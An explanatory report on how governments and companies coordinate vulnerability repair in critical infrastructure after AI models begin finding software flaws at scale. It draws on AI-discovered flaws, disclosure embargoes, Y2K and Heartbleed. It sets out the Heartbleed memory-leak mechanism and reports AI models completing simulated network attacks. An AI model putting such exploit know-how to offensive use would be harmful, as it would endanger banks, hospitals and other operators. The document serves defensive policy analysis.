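# How governments coordinate critical infrastructure after a sudden jump in AI capability

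## What governments must coordinate, and why time is the limit

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger a country's safety, health or economy, such as payments, electricity and hospitals. These services run on software, and flaws in it can let an attacker steal from a system, spy on it or shut it down. Finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled person days or months. In 2026 the most capable AI models began to find thousands of them. Governments had to work out how to warn the organisations that run these services, and help them fix the flaws, before criminals and hostile states had the same ability.

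The problem usually starts when an AI company tests an unreleased frontier model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) and learns that it can find serious flaws in software that banks, grids and hospitals use. Such an improvement is called a capability jump if it is large and fast enough to make defenders' plans out of date. The company can withhold the model, but competitors are building similar ones, and other organisations must do most of the repair work. Anthropic was in this position in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let selected organisations use it first. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, which other people then had to fix.

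### Who can do what

The developer knows what the model can do. It can report the flaws it finds and give pre-release access to trusted partners chosen for their ability to find and repair flaws. But it cannot change another company's product.

Writing a repair for a software flaw falls to the software's maker, which may be a large vendor or a few volunteers who maintain a free program in their spare time. Unless the maker runs the software itself, as a cloud service does, it depends on the operator, such as a bank, power company or hospital, to install the repair. Operators can't look for a flaw until someone tells them about it, or install a repair until someone has written it.

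Information-sharing centres, known in the US as ISACs, sit between these parties and are run by a sector to pass threat warnings among its members. A centre can reach many companies at once in language they understand, but it can't compel them to act, and an organisation that never joined may not get the warnings. Sector regulators have more power. A bank supervisor, for example, can examine a bank and require it to correct weaknesses. But these powers vary a great deal between sectors, and a regulator seldom has the engineers to write or test a repair. In the US, federal departments called sector risk management agencies also work with private owners, mainly by persuasion. CSC 2.0's *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2023) treats security as dependent on the strength of that relationship.

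Government coordination depends on private companies because they own most of the infrastructure. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), testimony from the US Congress's auditor, describes their share only as "most", which is about as precise as the evidence allows. The figure of 85 percent is widely cited, but the R Street Institute's *Is It Really 85 Percent?* traced it through government reports that quoted one another to an unsupported assertion by the Department of Homeland Security. For energy alone, the department's cybersecurity agency puts the share at more than 80 percent.

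That agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), can warn anyone but can order very few organizations to act. A federal statute lets it issue compulsory directives, which an earlier GAO review described as covering the civilian agencies of the executive branch. Some are standing directives, and others are emergency directives that require those agencies to act on a particular danger by a deadline. In June 2026 CISA issued a standing directive on which security flaws agencies should fix first. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, which was increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time left to fix them. Banks and power companies face the same pressure, but the directive was only advice for them. AFCEA, a defence-technology association,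 quoted the CISA official Chris Butera as saying, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch."

The orders have some effect outside federal agencies. When a directive concerns cloud computing, FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud providers, places a reporting requirement on the companies it has certified, according to its *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*. The June directive also told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run systems for them, but it did not bind those contractors itself, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. None of these requirements apply to a regional hospital with no federal contract. The US government therefore has to coordinate the repair of systems that it mostly does not own and cannot order others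 to fix.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, often a short program. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The case of wolfSSL, a free software library in billions of devices, shows how the three are related.

wolfSSL is a software library that encrypts connections and checks certificates, the digital documents by which a website proves its identity. In March 2026 a Claude model found that wolfSSL would accept certain forged certificates. Mythos Preview also built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic's public record of the case, shows that the company logged the flaw, sent it to the library's maintainers, and received their acknowledgement,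 all on 26 March.

If a criminal had found the flaw earlier and used it, that would have been a zero-day attack, which NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, defines as one exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The maker has had zero days to prepare. (People in the field also call the unknown flaw itself a zero-day.)

Anthropic instead told the maintainers before the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes CVD in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The finder and the maker often settle these questions between themselves. If a flaw affects many products or the maker doesn't answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC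 can step in.

An embargo is the agreed period of secrecy about a flaw. By long custom it lasts 90 days from discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. It is meant to keep attackers from learning about the flaw while the maker works on a fix. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and week, and that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too. It advises everyone in an embargo to be ready to end it immediately and publish whatever guidance they have.

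The wolfSSL embargo held. The maintainers released a patched version on 8 April, 13 days after the report. On 14 April, Openwall (2026) carried a notice that briefly described the flaw and recommended that users with affected builds update. From that point, a capable attacker could compare the old code with the new and see roughly where the weakness had been. Anthropic withheld the full technical account until 2 June, 55 days after the patch, to give users some time to install it.

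The record of the case doesn't show when a bank or a clinic installed the new version, and there couldn't be a single date, because other manufacturers build wolfSSL into their own products. Each manufacturer has to take the new version, test it and ship an update, and then each owner has to apply that update. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that repairing devices of this kind may need new firmware (the software built into the device) or even a physical replacement, and that nobody should expect either to happen quickly, if at all.

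### The timing condition

Lead time is the time between the warning to defenders and the day attackers can act on the same capability or flaw. To protect an operator, it has to cover every step of the repair:

$$\text{lead time} \;\geq\; \text{discovery} + \text{validation} + \text{writing the patch} + \text{installing it}$$

Discovery is the time defenders need to find the flaw once they have the warning or the model. Validation is the time needed to confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. If the right-hand side is larger, the difference is the number of days an attacker can use the flaw before the operator repairs it.

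In an invented example, defenders get 30 days of warning. They need 10 days to find a particular flaw, 5 to validate it and 20 to write the patch, and the median operator needs another 45 to install it. The repair takes 80 days, so the median operator is exposed for 50 days, and half of operators are exposed for longer. The patch comes out on day 35, so even an operator who installs it within the hour has been exposed for five days. The table varies the example one step at a time, and its numbers are also invented.

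| Case | Lead time | Discovery | Validation | Patch | Installation | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| AI cuts discovery to 1 day | 30 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 41 |
| AI also cuts patch writing to 5 days | 30 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 26 |
| Only installation gets faster | 30 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Attackers get the capability on day 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 65 |

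With these numbers, the median operator would be exposed for 15 days even if discovery, validation and patching were instant, because installation alone takes longer than the warning period.

The sum is a simplification because it covers only one flaw. When thousands are reported together, they wait for the same reviewers and maintainers, so validation and patching take longer. On the other hand, many exposed flaws are not attacked. In July 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the security company VulnCheck had found attackers using only about 1 percent of the flaws AI had discovered. This is less reassuring about the worst flaws than about the average one, because attackers choose their targets and counts of known attacks always lag behind the attacks themselves. Operators can also protect themselves without the patch, for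 example by requiring a second proof of identity at login or closing off parts of a network. These measures matter most when installation is slow.

### What AI shortens

The time needed to find flaws has shrunk the most. Several of Anthropic's partners told the company that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

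Validation has not kept pace with discovery. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard of flaws its models had found in open-source software listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent of those valid. Reviewers also reproduce each flaw, grade it and write a report that a maintainer can act on, and Anthropic calls this human work the rate-limiting step. The company has sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without independent review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them, which saves reviewers time but gives maintainers more work.

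In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, but that average could include only flaws already fixed, and maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By November the dashboard showed 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, because makers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports were recent. By contrast, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report first. So AI does seem able to speed up patch writing, at least where the finder also controls the code.

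AI has helped least with installing patches. A cloud provider can quickly update its service for most customers, but a hospital or a power company may have to test the patch against old equipment and then wait until it can safely switch that equipment off. Installation is hardest with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches, because a failed update can stop the service the patch was supposed to protect.

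### How lead time ends early

Everything so far assumes that defenders know how much warning they have. They don't, because other people decide when it ends.

A competitor can end this lead time by releasing a similar model. On 30 April 2026, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos had completed it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available, which was the difference that mattered for lead time.

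Ten attempts are too few to separate two successes from three, and the gap widened in later tests by the AI Security Institute, where a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same exercise 6 times in 10 and GPT-5.5 did so 3 times. The simulated networks had no defenders and the attacker began with a foothold inside, so the tests don't show that anyone with GPT-5.5 could break into a bank. The results still show that one company's decision to withhold a model gave defenders much less time than they might have planned for.

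Unauthorised access can end the lead time even sooner. A handful of people in a private online forum accessed Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaked information. They reportedly did not use it for hacking, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If they had been criminals, defenders would have had no lead time against them.

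Disclosure rules also limit the time. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 7 days for any that attackers are already using, and 45 days for the rest. Makers who are close to a fix can get short extensions. A shorter embargo makes sense if someone else's model is likely to find the same flaw soon, but it gives the maker less time to write a patch. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before it publishes full technical details, and longer if installation is unusually complex. The median operator in the example above needs 45 days to install a patch, so the details would normally come out 15 days before that operator had finished.

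### Trigger, channel, early access, repair time

Governments have faced versions of this problem since the 1990s, long before AI could find a flaw, and four questions make the episodes comparable. The first is what condition triggered a coordinated response, and whether it was set in advance or judged on the day. If the trigger comes late, lead time is lost before anyone starts work. The second is how the warning was sent and who didn't receive it, since an operator who hears nothing has no lead time, however early the first warning went out. The third is who got early access to the details of a flaw or to the model that could find it. Those organisations can start repairs while everyone else waits, but each addition to the list makes a leak more likely. The fourth is how long it took until operators had installed the patch. This is usually the hardest to establish because, although makers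 announce the day they release a patch, installation happens separately at thousands of organisations, many of which never report it.

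## 1996 to 2000: the Year 2000 problem and a deadline everyone knew

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the easiest of these episodes to time, because everyone knew years ahead when the repairs had to be ready. It arose from an effort to save memory. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's final report (2000), many programs and control systems stored the year as two digits, so 1999 was 99 and 2000 would be 00, which a program could take for 1900. In 1999, a pension program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 99 and get 64. In 2000, it would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. It might then stop, or calculate a wrong payment and send it to a bank.

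Programmers could rewrite a program to store four-digit years, or they could keep two digits and use a method known as windowing, which added a rule such as reading 00 to 49 as the 2000s and 50 to 99 as the 1900s. Two organisations that chose different cut-off years could still interpret the same two-digit year a century apart, so owners had to check the data they exchanged with others as well as their own code.

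Nobody could say with the same confidence what would break. Failures were hardest to predict in embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps, relays and medical devices. A single circuit board could carry 20 to 50 chips from various manufacturers, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, and two devices with the same name, model number and year could contain different mixes. A good test result for one device therefore didn't show that the other would work. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

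### A council with 23 months left

Although the deadline was known, it took a political judgement to trigger federal coordination, and that came long after the first warnings. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996, and its chairman, Stephen Horn, spent about two years urging the president to appoint a coordinator. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reported that only 21 percent of the critical systems in the 24 largest federal departments and agencies were ready in May 1997. President Clinton signed Executive Order 13073 on 4 February 1998, just under 23 months before the deadline. Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998) reported that, around that time, aviation officials admitted to Congress that their repairs were about nine months behind schedule.

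The White House order *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with a member from every executive department. Its chair, John Koskinen, was a former budget official who had managed the government shutdowns of 1995. He later wrote in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he may have been the only person willing to take the job. The order gave him real authority inside the government by requiring agency heads to give the repairs their highest priority and lend him staff and information. It required agencies only to "cooperate" with private operators of banks, telephones, hospitals and power plants. The economist Edward Yardeni thought this was not enough, and he titled one part of his analysis in *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) "Clinton's New Council Too Weak".

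Koskinen also lacked basic information. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* pointed out that nobody had a comprehensive picture of the country's readiness and suggested that the Council start by assembling one. The Council set up more than 25 working groups, each covering a sector and led by one or more federal agencies, which worked with over 250 outside organisations. Trade associations surveyed their members, and the Council published the results in quarterly assessments.

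This gave the government a channel to thousands of companies it could not command. But the figures came mostly from the companies, and they were often weeks or months old by publication. Owners were still finishing repairs in the meantime, so the figures tended to make things look worse to outsiders than they were.

In June 1999, Clinton added an Information Coordination Center for the date change, under The White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). About 175 to 200 people staffed it. Contributors reported only exceptions, which could move a sector from the default "green" to "yellow" or "red". Eleven private organisations reported on the status of industries such as electricity and telecommunications. The centre worked around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

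The centre was not meant to make decisions, though many senior agency officials were in the building. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the centre had done its job despite a late start and trouble in a December rehearsal. But no sector suffered a serious failure, so the centre's ability to manage one was never tested.

GAO noted that some other countries already had nationwide programmes when the Council was starting up. Many others were slower. About 120 governments sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there", Koskinen recalled. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened two months later with World Bank money. It sent bulletins to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, held regional conferences and passed on methods that had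 worked elsewhere. It was never formally part of the UN or the Bank, which spared it some of their procedures. By June 1999 more than 170 countries were sending delegates, and nearly all of them had a serious national programme. During the date change, 159 countries reported their status through the centre.

### Making it safe to share

Many companies knew which products failed and which repairs worked but did not disclose it. They told the Senate Special Committee that they feared lawsuits if a statement about readiness turned out to be wrong. Competitors who shared information also worried about antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between rivals. According to Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, the White House sent Congress a bill on 27 July 1998. Clinton signed the resulting law on 19 October, a little over 14 months before the deadline.

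The U.S. *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) addressed the fear of lawsuits partly by letting a company label a written statement about its own systems or products a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". In most private lawsuits, an opponent could not then use the statement against the company to prove that its contents were true. For example, a hospital could not use a device maker's list of failed tests to prove that the device was faulty. A judge could lift the protection in cases of bad faith or fraud.

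Second, anyone who sued over a false or misleading statement had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was material and that the speaker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. A company that repeated a statement was generally not liable if it made clear that the statement was someone else's or that it hadn't checked the facts.

The antitrust exemption covered companies that worked together solely to correct or avoid date failures, or that exchanged information for that purpose. It ran until July 2001 and did not cover boycotts, price-fixing or dividing up a market. Another clause helped with the surveys by protecting answers to any request that a federal agency designated as a special data-gathering request. Those answers were exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and neither the government nor anyone else could use them in a civil suit.

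The act protected only what a company said about a product. Customers could still sue if the product failed, and contracts and regulators' powers stayed the same. After the law passed, several large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and leading power companies held regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test for them. The President's Council credited the act with much of this, which is plausible, although the deadline also gave companies a reason to talk. Members of Congress soon proposed a similar law for cyber security, and later information-sharing law had to address the same fear of liability.

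### Banks, power companies and hospitals

Banks had the closest supervision. Federal regulators set three deadlines: 31 December 1998 for testing internal systems, 31 March 1999 for testing with outside service providers, and 30 June 1999 for finishing all tests on critical systems and putting most of the repaired systems into use. That left six months to fix any remaining problems. Examiners visited each bank, rated its progress and took action against banks that fell behind. They also examined the data processors and software vendors on which small banks relied.

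By April 1999 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had issued or agreed to 353 supervisory directives on Y2K. Its head told Congress that about 75 percent of national banks had fully tested their critical internal systems by the December deadline, and 95 percent by the end of March (Hawke, 1999, *Testimony of John D. Hawke, Jr*). About a quarter had missed the March deadline for testing with outside providers, but examiners still rated 96 percent of national banks satisfactory, a rating that allowed for short delays.

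By September, regulators had examined every insured institution at least twice and given the rating to 99.7 percent of them, according to the OCC's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress Made by Banks* (1999). The Federal Reserve had also built up extra currency and opened a special lending facility in case worried customers withdrew their savings.

The power industry mostly reported on itself. The Department of Energy asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary industry body that set reliability standards, to assess about 3,200 utilities and the grids that linked them. About 98 percent of supply and delivery organisations took part in NERC's November 1998 survey, and on average they had completed 44 percent of their repairs and tests. About 46 percent of the bulk power companies expected to miss the industry's target of June 1999. GAO reported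 these results in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) but had not validated them. It suggested that the department press the slower utilities to speed up, and an official replied that the department probably wouldn't press those with only a little work left.

Bank of America, one of the power companies' largest customers, was not reassured. A representative told a workshop that the bank had put backup generators on critical systems at 5,000 branches and that some utilities had never answered its questions, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Special Report*.

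In August 1999 the electric utility industry announced that more than 99 percent of critical elements were ready. *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (North American Electric Reliability Council, 1999) also reported that fewer than 3 percent of critical components had shown any date problem. Most of the errors were nuisances, such as a wrong date on a display, and did not affect the flow of electricity.

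Health was the most fragmented of the three sectors. The Senate committee's table of key partnerships listed two trade associations for pharmaceuticals and none for hospitals. On 10 June 1999, less than three weeks before the banks' last test date, the committee held a hearing titled "Y2K and Healthcare: It's Time for Triage".

A hospital could repair its own billing software, but it relied on manufacturers to tell it what was inside its dialysis machines and patient monitors. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs therefore ran a public clearinghouse for manufacturers' information on their devices, which received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999. The agency that ran Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, contacted about 1.2 million providers directly, which it had never done before.

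By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims with service dates in 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers who still had not upgraded their systems. Hospitals in Egypt and Sweden reported faults in dialysis machines, and hospitals in Sri Lanka reported faults in intensive-care equipment.

### Was the work needed?

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 problem. The federal government's share was $8.34 billion, and by December 1999 it reported that 99.9 percent of its critical systems were ready. Worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion for private organisations alone to $500 billion in total. All of these cost figures are uncertain, because organisations counted costs differently and many replaced old computers they would have replaced anyway.

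Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Critics pointed out that countries that had spent much less fared about as well, and concluded that much of the money had been wasted. The cooperation centre responded with a "spending index" for 50 countries, which adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems. The centre thought this made the differences look much smaller. But the index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a ratio of about 160 to 1. The number of automated systems can't explain that gap, because the index already adjusts for it.

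Cheaper repairs explain part of it. In 1996 a company could expect to pay $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and forecasters thought a shortage of programmers would push the price above $4. Instead it fell to a few cents, because automated tools became good at finding and fixing the dates. Late starters also knew where to look, because others had already tested power plants, telephone systems and lifts and found serious faults in only a small number of situations. If every country had waited, there would have been no such results to share.

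Much of the work was also done too late for outsiders to notice. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) was still calling for repairs, end-to-end tests and contingency plans two months before the date, and the Senate committee thought forecasters had underestimated how much other countries repaired in those months. Multinational companies fixed their foreign plants and pressed their host countries to prepare. Some operators set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, while others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand. Many poorer countries also had less that could go wrong, as Koskinen pointed out in an interview with the Office of International Information Programs (2000).

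Some systems did fail. A US military system that processed satellite intelligence went down shortly after midnight Greenwich time and returned to full operation on 3 January. Wind-shear warnings failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. The Senate committee listed hundreds of smaller incidents, though it could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K had caused it. The list is probably also incomplete. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the cooperation centre although reliable news services had found some there, and companies had little reason to publicise their mistakes.

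The comparison between countries is weak evidence about what would have happened without repairs, because the countries that spent little used tools and test results that others had paid for. Comparing users of the same software gives better evidence. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash, a payment program, charged some customers twice. The misdated Medicare claims followed the same pattern. Cases like these help justify the money spent on repairing billing, payment and records systems, where a wrong date makes the calculation wrong.

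The critics have a stronger case on the physical networks. Experts consulted for GAO's review of telephone companies, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), thought basic service was unlikely to fail at once even if nobody repaired the networks. NERC's results suggest that most power equipment would have kept running. Much of the spending on these networks went to finding out that little was wrong. That was worth knowing in 1998, when forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of chips to fail, but it doesn't show that the work prevented a blackout. The Senate committee and the cooperation centre both concluded that the effort had been justified, but both had helped to run the campaign they were assessing.

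### What carries over to AI

Within months of the date change, officials were arguing about whether the Y2K methods would work on other problems. The White House budget office told GAO that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, while security involved a rapidly changing threat. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique but thought that many of the methods would work elsewhere.

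Bank regulators preparing for Y2K could set deadlines six months before 1 January 2000, but nobody knows in advance when an AI capability jump will come. A regulator preparing for a more capable model has to count its deadlines from the arrival of a warning, and attackers may already have started by then. The Y2K coordinating bodies were also temporary. The President's Council closed at the end of March 2000, and the cooperation centre was due to disband on 1 March. Capability jumps can recur with each new model, so having to appoint a coordinator each time will use up weeks of lead time.

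Adversaries change the risks as well as the timetable. An unrepaired machine in Y2K usually harmed only its owner and those who exchanged data with it, but an attacker can search for the weakest hospital and use its machines to reach others. Adversaries also limit what governments can publish. During Y2K the government could publish which medical devices would fail, and everyone gained, so nobody needed privileged early access. But a public list of devices with unrepaired security flaws would help attackers choose their targets. Late starters in 1999 got better tools at a lower price, whereas an operator that is slow to install a security patch is exposed to anyone who has studied the patch.

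Other parts of the Year 2000 response transfer well. Outside examiners judged companies' readiness better than trade bodies' surveys of their own members did, and checking a shared software vendor helped many small banks at once. Legal protection for honest disclosure is at least as useful for security flaws as it was for Year 2000 faults, though information about security flaws should go only to a restricted audience. By June 2000, finance and telecommunications each had an information-sharing centre for that purpose.

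Owners also have to know what systems they run. Many organisations made their first complete inventory of computer systems because of Y2K. Before then, the Department of Defense did not know how many critical systems it had. An operator without an inventory can't tell whether a software warning affects its systems, however early it comes.

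## 2014: Heartbleed and the question of who is told first

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that websites, mail servers and network devices use to encrypt their connections. The OpenSSL project made it public on 7 April 2014. Everyone had known about the Year 2000 deadline for years, but only a few people knew about Heartbleed in advance, and they had to decide whom to tell. They warned a handful of internet companies, but most governments, banks and hospitals found out at the same time as attackers.

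### How the flaw worked

Encrypted connections have an optional feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still there. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent five letters and said there were 60,000, the server would return the five letters followed by the next 59,995 characters in its memory. A single request could extract about 64 kilobytes, and the attacker could send as many requests as they liked.

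That memory could hold other visitors' passwords or the site's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. Anyone who copied the key could impersonate the site and often decrypt traffic recorded earlier. OpenSSL had shipped the faulty code since March 2012, according to the main measurement study, *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014).

OpenSSL fixed its code with only one extra length check. After installing the new version, operators also had to create a new private key, get a certificate for it and revoke (cancel) the old certificate, in case somebody had already copied the old key.

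### From private report to publication

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on or before 21 March, the day Google wrote a patch for its own servers. Google told OpenSSL on 1 April, at least 11 days later. Mark Cox of OpenSSL said Google told them then that it had already "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo" (Illawarra Mercury, *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*).

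Google never named those providers. CloudFlare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, patched its servers on 31 March. Its chief executive told eWEEK that researchers involved in the discovery had warned the company. The warning probably came from Google, since only Google is known to have found the flaw by then. Akamai, which is in the same business, patched on 4 April after hearing from someone in the OpenSSL community. Facebook also knew early but wouldn't say how it found out.

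Meanwhile the Finnish security company Codenomicon found the same flaw while improving its testing tools. Eronen (2014), of Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, said Codenomicon found it on the morning of 3 April and told the centre that afternoon. The centre reproduced the flaw within hours, then spent a couple of days writing a technical report and planning coordination. It asked CERT/CC for an identification number for "a critical issue in OpenSSL" but gave no details. A domain record posted by the security developer known as Solar Designer (2014) shows that Codenomicon registered heartbleed.com on 5 April.

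By now OpenSSL had also begun to warn others, through the Linux distributor Red Hat. The Debian developer Yves-Alexis Perez wrote a timeline of the last day, and Danen (2014) of Red Hat added corrections. At 06:10 UTC on 7 April, Red Hat emailed a private list of operating-system distributors, offering details on request and giving 9 April as the publication date. At about 15:30 the Finnish centre reported the flaw to OpenSSL, which released the repaired version at 17:49.

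The second report ended the embargo two days early. A Red Hat employee quoted by Perez (2014) suspected OpenSSL had reasoned that if two groups had found the flaw independently, criminals probably had too, so everyone should know at once. He admitted that this was partly a guess, but Durumeric and colleagues also attribute the decision to the second discovery.

SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux had less than a day's warning. Ubuntu, Cisco, Juniper, Amazon Web Services and Yahoo had none. According to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary of a newspaper investigation, some distributors missed out because the Red Hat employee who sent the email had gone to bed. Red Hat's side disputed this, saying its team worked across time zones and would have answered promptly. Finland's government had known for four days, while Australia's national response team learned of the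 bug when the public did.

### How quickly operators repaired their systems

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning two days after Heartbleed became public. They sent servers a malformed heartbeat that only vulnerable servers would answer, with harmless padding. Many sites had patched before the scans began, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been vulnerable at the start.

For the upper limit, they found that 60 percent of encrypted sites among the million most popular supported heartbeats, and that 91 percent of those ran web server software known to be affected. For the lower limit, they used an earlier survey in which 32.6 percent of sites supported encryption versions that OpenSSL had introduced along with the heartbeat, and 72.7 percent of those ran affected software.

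$$0.60 \times 0.91 \approx 0.55 \qquad\qquad 0.326 \times 0.727 \approx 0.24$$

Between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable to Heartbleed when OpenSSL published the flaw. They included at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites, and all but five of those had patched within 22 hours. After two days, none of the top 500 was still vulnerable. Among all encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5 percent were still vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1 percent on 4 June, with most of the improvement in the first two weeks. The real shares were somewhat higher, because the scanner wrongly marked between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of servers as safe.

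Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting companies, contained 57 percent of the vulnerable servers found on 9 April. When several of these companies patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent in one day. A coordinator with a small staff could have achieved a lot by telephoning the operators of these ten networks.

Operators were much worse at replacing keys than at installing the patch. About 73 percent of the servers that were vulnerable on 9 April had the patch within a month, but only 10 percent of the vulnerable popular sites had replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did, 14 percent reused the old private key, which gave them no protection, and only 19 percent revoked the old certificate. These figures leave out the most diligent operators, who had patched before the first scan. Still, they show that a count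 of installed patches can badly overstate how much of a repair is complete.

The researchers also searched stored network traffic for attacks and found none before publication. The first attempt came 21 and a half hours after it. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, though about two thirds of the attempts came from services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable.

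### The notification experiment

Three weeks after Heartbleed's disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether telling operators directly would still help. A scan on 24 April had found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices such as printers and firewalls, 56 percent of the total, because owners probably had no patch to install. They also excluded two organisations that did not manage the machines registered to them. They looked up the contact address for each remaining network and split the contacts at random into two groups.

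The first group got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide. The second group got the same email on 7 May and served as a control until then. The researchers counted a contact as having reacted once at least one machine on its list was patched.

| Time after the first emails | Already notified | Not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
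| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The difference at eight days was 12.7 percentage points, a 47 percent increase over the group still waiting. The second group caught up after it received its emails, and both levelled off at around 57 percent. The emails probably caused the difference, because contacts were assigned to the groups at random. But a contact was counted as having patched after repairing just one machine, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how many machines became safe.

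Seventeen contacts answered a follow-up survey, and all of them had known about Heartbleed and done some repairs before the email arrived. They usually explained that their own scans had missed the remaining unpatched machines or that somebody else controlled those machines. This is a tiny sample of the most cooperative operators, but it fits the result that a list of specific machines was still useful after three weeks of worldwide publicity.

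### Banks, a tax agency and a hospital group

US bank regulators issued a joint alert on 10 April, three days after publication. The FDIC's *Technology Alert* (2014) passed it on the next day to every bank the agency supervised. It told banks to upgrade as soon as possible and to check on their suppliers, but set no deadline. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco added that banks should consider replacing keys and certificates. The OCC's *Information Security Vulnerability in OpenSSL Encryption Tool (Heartbleed)* (2014) followed on 25 April. By then it was clear that printers, network devices and mobile phones might also be affected, so a bank that had checked only its website after the first alert had to check again.

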